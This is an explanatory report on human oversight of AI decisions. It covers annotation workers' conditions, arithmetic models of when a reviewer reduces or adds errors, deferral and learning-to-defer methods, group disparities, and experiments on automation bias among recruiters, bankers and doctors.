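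Workers also complain about time pressure. Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte* reports that Outlier's workers get 20 minutes for a task and that their pay of $20 an hour halves if they take longer. A researcher who interviewed workers told Reuters that the platform had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows about seven minutes per task even without sleep. Raters this rushed can't think for long about whether a joke is cruel, so the pressure probably harms the quality of their ratings as well as their working conditions.

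Well-qualified raters report similar treatment. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) reports that a worker who sued Surge AI in May 2025 made much the same allegation, and also alleged unpaid training and wrongful classification as a contractor. Huang and colleagues, whose project aimed to give the public a voice in AI, used Surge AI to recruit the people who compared their two models. They state that they paid at least California's minimum wage.

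The material workers review can harm them. In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI, alleging that reading and viewing content about suicide, bestiality and violence against women and children had left some of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, and that they never received the counselling they were promised. The company replied that such work is critical to safe AI and that it doesn't take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material, according to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*.

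Outsourcing makes it hard for workers to hold anyone responsible. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes a Kenyan woman who worked nights for the outsourcing firm Sama while Meta's tracking system logged her bathroom breaks. In April 2026, Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant after Meta ended the contract. Arends cites the Dutch research centre SOMO, which found that five large technology companies use at least 30 intermediaries for such work.

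Developers could fix much of this by paying for the time tasks take and collecting less data about workers. Exposure to disturbing material is harder to avoid, because people have to read some of it to teach a model what to refuse. Constitutional AI reduces this exposure by having a model make many of the comparisons, but fewer people have a say in what counts as harmful.

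## Formal models of when a human reviewer helps

If a clerk checks the decisions of the bank's loan model, simple arithmetic can show whether she makes them more accurate. Let e be the share of decisions that the model gets wrong, d the share of those wrong decisions that the clerk corrects, and f the share of right decisions that she changes to wrong ones.

*AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines human oversight as a function that takes a case, the machine's output and the person's own expertise, and returns either "accept" or "reject". In a yes/no decision, rejecting the output means giving the opposite answer, so every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. The error rate after review is therefore

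e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand part counts the mistakes the clerk misses, and the right-hand part counts the ones she introduces. Review reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a reviewer at a bank corrects half of a model's mistakes and wrongly overturns 3% of its right decisions. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, 1,000 applications contain 200 mistakes. She corrects 100 of them and overturns 24 of the 800 right decisions, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 12.4%. If the bank then buys a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, she corrects 25 of 50 mistakes but overturns about 28 of 950 right decisions, which raises the error rate from 5% to 5.35%. Her review now adds errors because, although she corrects and overturns decisions at the same rates as before, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right decisions to overturn.

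This clerk's review does as much good as harm when the model is wrong 5.7% of the time, which is f/(d + f). Equivalently, her review helps if more than half of her overrides are right, and 81% are with the worse model but only 47% with the better one. If a model were wrong only 1% of the time, her review would do more harm than good if she overturned more than one in 200 of its right decisions.

Something like this can happen with real tools. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked debt lawsuits with an AI tool's help were slightly less accurate than the tool alone on six of seven requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

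The formula gives all errors equal weight, which the bank's critics may not accept. Suppose the clerk reviews only refusals, the model is wrong about 5% of them, and a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an unpaid loan. In every 1,000 refusals, she corrects 25 errors, which now count as 75, and approves about 28 bad loans, which still count as about 28. Her review then does much more good than harm, even though it increases the total number of errors.

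### How readily the reviewer overrides

A clerk reviewing an AI's decisions can correct more mistakes by overriding more often, but she will also overturn more correct decisions. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes between how well the clerk can tell wrong decisions from right ones and how suspicious she must be before she overrides one.

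Assume that the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for right decisions and an equally wide one, centred higher, for wrong decisions. If she corrects 50% of mistakes and spoils 3% of right decisions, the centres are 1.88 standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens if she moves her threshold by half a standard deviation in either direction.

| Clerk's threshold | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left with the 20% model | Errors left with the 5% model |
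|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 69% | 8.4% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| As before | 50% | 3% | 12.4% | 5.35% |
| Higher | 31% | 0.9% | 14.5% | 4.3% |

So the clerk who made the better model's decisions worse could improve them by overriding less, even though she would miss more than two-thirds of the model's mistakes. A bank that upgrades its model should tell its clerks how accurate the new one is. Rewarding them for the number of mistakes they catch will push them towards the top row.

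### Equal machine errors, unequal corrections

Now suppose the model is wrong about 20% of applicants in each of two groups, and the clerk wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions in both. She corrects 70% of the mistakes about people whose payslips and careers look familiar to her, but only 30% of the mistakes about everyone else. After review, the error rate is 8.4% for the familiar group and 16.4% for the other. If the groups are equal in size, the overall rate is 12.4%, the same as in the first example, so a bank that looked only at the overall rate would miss the difference between the groups.

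Review has made the outcome less equal, but both groups are better off with it. If the bank abolished review for the sake of equality, everyone would go back to an error rate of 20%. The case for abolition is much stronger if the clerk corrects fewer than 12% of the mistakes about the unfamiliar group, because review would then leave that group worse off.

Some kinds of unfairness don't fit the formula. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may be below the provider's minimum, but the person overseeing the system or that person's supervisor will often have to decide whether it is unfair. Nobody can say which of the seven women was wrongly rejected, so a reviewer has no specific error to correct.

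### Sending only the doubtful cases

The bank could instead use deferral, in which the clerk decides only the doubtful cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a program should leave a case undecided rather than risk an error.

Let an error cost 1, a review cost c, and the clerk be wrong at rate h. If the model decides, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong. If the clerk decides, the expected cost is c + h. The bank should therefore defer a case to the clerk when the model's chance of error exceeds c + h. If an error costs €1,000, a review costs €50 and the clerk is wrong 10% of the time, then c is 0.05, h is 0.10, and the bank should defer whenever the model's confidence is below 85%. At 80% confidence, letting the model decide costs €200 on average and asking the clerk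 costs €150. At 90%, letting the model decide costs €100, so the model should decide.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, so that it is right about 85% of the time when it reports 85% confidence. *ELICITED* (2026) tested language models on medical triage, where a dangerous error is to rate a patient as far less urgent than they are. Most models that made enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their dangerous errors, so a confidence threshold might catch some of them. For the other models, a hospital would need a different signal to catch such errors.

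*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a rule for withholding predictions that doesn't use confidence scores. If about half of the past applicants with identical entries repaid their loans, the data contradict both "they all repay" and "they all default", so the program makes no prediction for new applicants with those entries. The rule identifies applicants for whom giving everyone the same answer would be wrong, but it doesn't tell the clerk how to distinguish between them.

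### Learning whom to trust

A clerk isn't equally good at every case, so a single value of h is crude. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about each of two files. The clerk reads foreign payslips well and would be wrong about the first file only 5% of the time. Adding the cost of review brings this to 0.10, which is still below the model's 0.20, so the bank should defer the file to her. She is poor at judging irregular self-employed income and would be wrong about the second file 30% of the time, so the bank should let the model decide that one, even with its 20% chance of error.

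Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system to make this comparison. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. One, Compare Confidence, trains a classifier together with a second model that predicts human error, and uses the difference between their confidence scores to decide whether to defer to the human.

It may seem that the clerk and the model could manage without such training, each stating a probability and the more confident one prevailing. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can make matters worse even if both sets of probabilities are accurate. A made-up group of 100 applicants shows how:

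| Applicants | Clerk's estimate that they will repay | Model's estimate | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 |
| 45 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

The clerk gives 50 people a 90% chance of repaying, and 45 of them do. She gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them repay. Her estimates are perfectly calibrated, and so are the model's. If either decided alone and approved everyone above 50%, 75 decisions would be correct. But in the ten cases where they disagree, the more confident one is always wrong, so following the more confident one gets only 70 right.

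The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns such probabilities into a yes or no, including averages and majority votes. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it will do worse than the less accurate of the two in some situation. The exception is that a calibrated reviewer who is completely sure can safely overrule the model, so one defensible design lets the model decide and has the reviewer override only obvious errors. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because she may be right far less often in the cases where the model disagrees with her.

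People and machines can still work well together. In the example, the bank would get 80 cases right if it refused anyone whom either the clerk or the model doubts, which is more than either gets right alone. But it could discover this rule only from records of what the clerk and the model each predicted and what the applicants then did. Peng and colleagues conclude that collaboration can be guaranteed to work only with such joint records or with independent judgements, and that nobody can generally ensure independence between a person and an algorithm. The method called learning to defer relies on joint records.

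### When reviewers run out of time

The deferral rule treats the penalty for a review as fixed, but delays can raise it. If the rule sends the clerks 200 files a day and they can decide only 100, then after five days 500 applicants are waiting, some of them past the date they needed the money. If the delay raises the penalty from 0.05 to 0.15, the model should defer only when its confidence is below 75%.

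*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) builds this queue into the model by penalizing waiting as well as the use of expert time. In the model, the system learns the right answer to a deferred case only after an expert has reviewed it, so a backlog also slows learning. A related weakness of most earlier methods is that they fix their deferral rule in advance from old records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns what each person or program is good at during the work and keeps them all within their long-run capacity.

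If the clerks can review only 100 files, the bank should choose the ones where the model's chance of error exceeds theirs by the most. Choosing well makes a large difference. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents extract data from clinical trial reports and flag entries they disagree on. They flagged 15.6% of entries, and about 27% of those were wrong. Reviewing the flagged entries raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number at random raised it to 93.0%.

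The random figure is for a reviewer who fixes every error and spoils nothing. With the bank's clerk, who corrects half of the errors and spoils 3% of the right entries, reviewing the flagged entries would gain about 1.8 percentage points instead of 3.5, and reviewing random entries only about 0.2 instead of 1.3. An imperfect reviewer therefore needs good targeting even more than a perfect one, because targeting raises the error rate among the cases she sees.

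Organisations can also direct review at decisions that are likely to be unfair. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), an audit ranked hiring decisions by how biased they were. The top 5% included 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random 5% of decisions. Choosing files by the candidate's demographic group did no better than chance. These figures measure how many harmed candidates would reach a reviewer, who would still have to recognise and correct the harm.

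### Who gets deferred

Even when the clerk is excellent, deferral can leave a disadvantaged group worse off because of the cases that never reach her. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 of 100 salaried applicants and 20 of 100 self-employed ones, and defers the 30 files in each group where its confidence is lowest. Those files include all 10 of the salaried errors but only 5 of the self-employed errors. Among the cases it keeps, the model is now wrong about no salaried applicants and 15 of 70 self-employed ones, or 21%, so the gap in error rates has grown from 10 percentage points to 21.

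Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that such gaps grew in five datasets of images and text. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, skipping the half of cases the model was least sure about raised its accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model skipped more cases.

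This happens because a model can be confident when it is wrong. One of the models was trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as the sign of the condition. It will then classify an untreated patient as healthy with high confidence, and a deferral rule based on confidence will not send that patient's scan to a doctor. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before applying such a rule, skipping uncertain cases helped all the groups. This remedy requires developers to know each person's group during training, and they often don't.

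A system may also defer a larger share of cases from some groups than from others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that the shares will be equal at every threshold only if the system's confidence scores are statistically independent of group. Without that independence, the shares may still match at one threshold, but accuracy may differ between groups even there. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that setting a maximum error rate for each group doesn't solve the problem, because the system can meet the limit for a group it serves badly by answering fewer of that group's cases.

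Models can defer at similar rates across groups, and unequal rates aren't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict pupils' answers in mathematics. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rates differed more by age, at 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

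Deferral helps an applicant if the clerk is more accurate than the model, but Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) emphasise its disadvantages in *Unequal Uncertainty*. They consider a lender whose staff see the model's prediction only when it is fairly certain. Predictions are less certain for groups that are rare in old lending data or have patchy credit histories, so more people in these groups wait longer and get a decision that depends on which loan officer they are assigned. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act.

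They prefer "selective friction", in which staff always see the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They argue for it mainly on legal grounds and say it is uncertain whether the flag improves decisions. The flag might also prejudice the officer against the same applicants, which would be little better than making them wait.

Designers can build fairness into the deferral rule. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), an early version by Madras and colleagues penalised differences between groups in false positives and false negatives, but it needed each new patient's group as an input. The paper also reports that existing medical imaging benchmarks don't test fairness, deferral and reviewers' workload together, so a method can do well on one without being tested on the others.

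### How the person and the program take turns

The models described so far give the person one chance to act. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by how many times a program consults a person and whether the answers matter. It treats the person as an oracle, a term from computability theory for a source that a program can question without knowing how it reaches its answers. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results.

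They illustrate their three types with a route planner:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the planner offers one route and the driver takes it or leaves it. The person can stop the process but can't change its result.
- In *endpoint action*, the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. The program asks a single real question at the end, and the answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction*, the driver says she wants to visit her sister, and the planner asks when, with whom and with how much luggage, choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. It might end by suggesting the train.

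This classification doesn't match the distinction between a gate and a switch. A clerk who must approve each refusal but can't turn it into a loan is a gate, yet Chiodo and colleagues would call her role trivial monitoring. She also can't correct mistakes as the review formula defines correction, because if she blocks a wrongful refusal, the applicant gets no decision rather than a loan.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because a program that can ask more questions can solve more problems with the same person's help, and the person has more chances to notice that something is wrong. The mathematics supports the claim about solving problems, but whether the interaction is safer depends on how good the answers are. A clerk who answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Chiodo and colleagues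 recognise that long interactions can tire people and let their biases accumulate. They also point out that twenty yes/no questions are equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, which no human could use, so the form of the questions matters as well as their number.

Chiodo and colleagues group the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail into five families, based partly on ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups. Developers at these start-ups repeatedly dismissed problems as human error and so not their responsibility. The last column of the table links each family to the review formula, a connection that Chiodo and colleagues don't make.

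| Where the failure lies | Examples | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Biased outputs, unexpected inputs | More errors to catch (higher e) |
| The process and workflow | Too little time or power to act, late warnings | Fewer corrections (lower d) |
| The interface between person and machine | Incomplete outputs, confusing screens, poor training | Fewer corrections and more spoiled decisions (lower d, higher f) |
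| The person | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | Mostly fewer corrections (lower d) |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, political pressure, lack of resources | Any of these |

Only one of the five families concerns the human reviewer. It includes selective adherence, in which people follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it matches their stereotypes. This is one reason a clerk might correct 70% of the mistakes about one group and 30% of those about another.

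Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is a trade-off between explainability and responsibility. If the program asks the clerk many questions, anyone can later read them and see what went into the decision. But if the decision turns out badly, it is hard to tell which answer or piece of software was the cause. If she only approves the result at the end, her part is clear, but it is hard to see how the program reached that result.

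They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong for an informal argument. They argue that keeping a log wouldn't solve the problem, because a log doesn't show how much each answer mattered. But if the software always gives the same output for the same inputs, an investigator could rerun it with one answer changed. This would often work for a short exchange, but less well for a long one, where a changed answer leads to questions that nobody asked the clerk. Endpoint action is also less clear than it looks, because the person who approved the decision may be only a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

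For the hard cases, they suggest that courts borrow from British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers exposed by several employers couldn't prove whose asbestos had made them ill, so the courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to the length of exposure. Similarly, a bank that overworked its clerks and a developer that sold it a biased model could share the damages for a wrongful refusal, so that the clerk would not have to take all the blame. Judges would find these shares harder to calculate than shares based on years of employment.

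### Where real reviewers depart from the models

All these calculations treat the reviewer's error rates as known and stable, but in practice those rates depend on what she has just been doing. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and the clerk wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions throughout the day. If she corrects half of the model's mistakes in the morning, review cuts the error rate to 7.7%. If she is tired by late afternoon and corrects only a fifth, review raises it to 10.7%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that bases its decision to defer to a person partly on how much work she has already done, and sets both upper and lower limits on her workload.

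Deferral can change the reviewer's accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues found that the methods they tested defer rare kinds of case far more often than common ones. On a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data, systems meant to defer about 10% of all scans deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The reviewer may then get cases that are nearly all alike.

To test how this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 volunteers sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Volunteers who saw equal numbers of each recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies, but those who saw 90% smooth galaxies recognised only 62% of them. The same happened with non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority. The volunteers seem to have expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after a long run of identical answers, though this explanation comes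 from an exploratory analysis. They weren't experts and had little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital. But a bank that measured its clerks' accuracy on a random sample of files could still get h wrong for the files they actually receive.

The models also assume that someone eventually learns the right answer. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a credit model predicts an event that may never happen, whatever the bank decides. To estimate how many of the applicants it would otherwise refuse would repay, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of them and accept that some won't.

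## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong and unfair advice

In an experiment, researchers can plant mistakes and count how many of them reviewers catch, whereas a bank can rarely count the mistakes its clerks miss. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a similar experiment with hiring and lending professionals.

### Recruiters and bankers

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, because participants who know that an applicant is invented may not care who gets the job. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for work, and played a trust game, which stood in for a loan. The borrower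 in the game receives 100 points, turns them into 300 and decides how many to give back. The average applicant completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The discriminatory models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. They gave men much higher grades than women, and Germans somewhat higher grades than Italians. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Experts in a follow-up workshop pointed out that this is a weak kind of fairness, because other details such as income can partly reveal them. The researchers had first tried a standard correction that gives some training examples more weight than others, but couldn't get it to work for both gender and nationality at the same time.

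Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory AI's. The researchers told the discriminatory AI's users that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told the fair AI's users that relying on it would avoid discrimination. All the professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more.

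The reviewers followed the fair and unfair AIs equally often, but neither influenced them much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, stresses that overseers are "just as likely" to follow either kind of AI. That is accurate, but it may suggest that the reviewers usually did what the AI advised, when they came close to ignoring it.

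Ignoring it cost them money, as the table shows.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the applicants bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

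Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking at random, and having an AI didn't improve their choices. The models' lead is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 applicants. The table also shows that the professionals would have earned more by following the discriminatory AI than by following the fair one, so they had a small financial reason to follow the discriminatory one.

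### What happened to the bias

On their own, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, so the gender bias that the fair AI reduced was a bias against men. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their peer-reviewed paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), that this bias disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the discriminatory one. The full report's summary agrees with the paper, but its main analysis describes gender discrimination as lower with either AI and reports the reversal among male professionals. The discriminatory AI clearly moved choices towards men, but it is less clear that the professionals as a whole ended up favouring men.

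The results for nationality are simpler. Professionals chose Italians less often when they used the discriminatory AI. The fair AI changed little, and German professionals still preferred Germans. The fair AI did not grade applicants on nationality, but their nationality was still on the screen. If a bank removes sensitive information from its model but leaves it in the clerk's file, the clerk can still discriminate.

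It's unclear why the fair AI helped with one bias and not the other. The professionals had rated gender the least important of the six characteristics, so perhaps the AI's grades for the other characteristics displaced a weak preference more easily than a stronger one. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the economist T. A. Khan's concern that an accurate and unbiased AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate. Suppose a recruiter hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. Her true quality is 7 and his is 6. An AI that reports both correctly shows a gap of one point, so the man gets the job even though the woman is the better candidate. Without the AI, the recruiter might guess 8 for her and 5 for him, and hire her.

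If this happened often, prejudices would influence choices more strongly with an AI than without one. In the experiment, they had about the same influence in all three groups, which Gaudeul and colleagues find reassuring. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers hardly used the AI, so it had little chance to make their choices more discriminatory.

### What the professionals said afterwards

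The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held group workshops with seven of them. Most viewed AI positively. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they generally sided with the employer. The EDPS cites this tendency as a weakness of institutional oversight. A German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

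The interviewees thought they could judge an individual case better than the AI because they saw how its details fitted together. One compared a German man near retirement with a younger Italian woman, inferring experience from age and likely wages from nationality, even though the screen showed applicants' incomes. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that such people underestimate the model. The screen gave each characteristic its own plus or minus, so the AI seemed to simply add them up, but the model could combine them in more complicated ways. An explanation intended to help the reviewers may have given them a mistaken reason to overrule the AI.

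Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system and, above all, to learn afterwards whether they had been right. Bankers in particular said they would come to trust a system by checking its past recommendations against what borrowers later did. The experiment gave participants no such feedback while they were choosing.

Thirteen volunteers can't be taken to represent 1,411 people, and the larger group's answers give reason for caution about people's accounts of their own decisions. Professionals who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. Those given the discriminatory AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair AI, although the researchers had told them about the difference. A reviewer's assurance that she took a system's bias into account is therefore poor evidence that she did.

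### Equally good candidates

Participants in a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, followed AI advice much more readily. In the study, 528 people screened job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates without AI, but when a biased AI favoured certain candidates, they chose those candidates up to 90% of the time.

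The 90% is the highest rate, so it doesn't describe the average participant. It is still far above the JRC's 55%, probably in large part because the two studies used different kinds of candidates. The Washington researchers matched the competing CVs for quality. Someone choosing between two equally good candidates has no reason to resist a recommendation, and following it seems harmless. The JRC's applicants could also differ in income, education or interview score, so the professionals had their own reasons to prefer one of them.

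Like the judge who sees one defendant at a time, a recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time can't see this kind of discrimination, because each choice between equally qualified candidates is defensible by itself.

Reviewers may also look for bias in the wrong direction. Guey and colleagues asked ten language models, in 12 languages, whether they agreed with statements about work, and the answers from all ten tended to favour female managers and older workers. The models may behave differently when ranking real CVs in recruitment software. But a recruiter whose training covers only AI bias against women might overlook a model that disadvantages men.

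### Doctors with wrong diagnoses

Factual errors should be easier to catch than unfair patterns, because a reviewer can find a factual error within a single case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether 44 doctors in Pakistan would catch such errors. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference works and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, by now an old model. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

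Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. For each doctor's top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because they include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were about equally hard, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors, 23 points below the first group. The same calculation suggests that they also put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, so the errors misled many of the doctors but probably not most of them. Some never saw the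 errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, so the harm from the wrong advice is hard to measure. Correct advice presumably raised the first group's scores, so part of the gap reflects help that the second group didn't get. If unaided doctors would have scored 75% on such cases, for example, 10 of the 23 points would be lost help and 13 would be harm from the errors. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had this 20-hour training, but not that the training was wasted.

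Zwaan and colleagues object that the trial shows the effect of false information in general, not automation bias. A doctor who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes might have accepted it just as often. The researchers would have needed another group that got the same errors from a person to separate the two explanations.

The objection seems right, and it affects the choice of remedy. If plausible errors mislead doctors whatever their source, warning them about trusting machines too much won't solve the problem, and may just send them to an equally mistaken colleague. But the objection doesn't help anyone who relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors. A hospital needs to know how many errors get through, even if doctors would have missed the same errors on paper.

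### When the evidence contradicts the label

Doctors normally see what happens to their patients, which should teach them to distrust a bad system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. The instructions said that an AI had classified the patients by sensitivity to a new drug, half as high and half as low. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

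The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work for either in the second. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
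| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

The doctors had enough information to find the mistake, but acting on the labels made it harder to see. In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At those rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover, so a doctor who only counted recoveries would think the labels were right. To find the mistake, she would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, and only about three patients in the first group went without the drug.

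The labels would have harmed real patients. About five more of the 30 patients in the second group would have recovered if the doctors had treated them as often as the first group. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the doctors still believed that it worked, and that it worked better for patients with the favourable label.

Unlike the doctors, who learned what happened to the patients they left untreated, a loan clerk never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

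As with the diagnosis trial, it is doubtful that AI as such was the cause. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the experiment on members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI, and found much the same pattern. In the first of the new experiments, doctors who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, weren't significantly more influenced by its labels. People may simply find it hard to unlearn a category they were given at the start.

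Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to hospitals. The doctors knew only each patient's label and had no examination or history that could have made them suspicious. The study also had no comparison group that treated the patients without labels. In the doctors' defence, Vinas and colleagues note that medical training encourages them to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is usually sensible, because a doctor who questioned every classification after 60 patients would often mistake chance for evidence.

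### Too much trust and too little

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the discriminatory AI led them to decide against Italians in some cases. The same people can show both tendencies, and sometimes a single habit produces both.

Suppose a clerk follows 60% of a model's recommendations but can't tell the good ones from the bad. The model is correct for 80 of 100 applicants. She rejects 32 of its good recommendations, which looks like aversion, and accepts 12 of its bad ones, which looks like automation bias. If her manager persuades her to follow 80%, she rejects only 16 good recommendations but accepts 16 bad ones. Changing how much she trusts the model reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, as changing the threshold for overriding does.

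Trust can also depend on whether the advice fits what the reviewer already believes. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research on police officers who followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition. A clerk who already doubts self-employed applicants might similarly accept the model's refusals of them (automation bias) and look for faults in its approvals (aversion).

Gaudeul and colleagues believe their professionals behaved this way, overriding the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred and following the discriminatory AI more often when it matched their preferences. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation. Personal preferences influenced choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the professionals may just have added the AI's grade to their own inclinations. They would then agree more often with an AI that matched those inclinations, without trusting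 it any more. The full report is also inconsistent about whether the discriminatory AI's bias towards Germans had more effect on Italian or German professionals.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the kind of judgement involved. The interviewees were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge soft qualities such as how an interview went. They also accepted its help more readily for trivial decisions. The same recruiter could therefore accept a credit score without question but dismiss an interview grade. Doctors also defer more when they see the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

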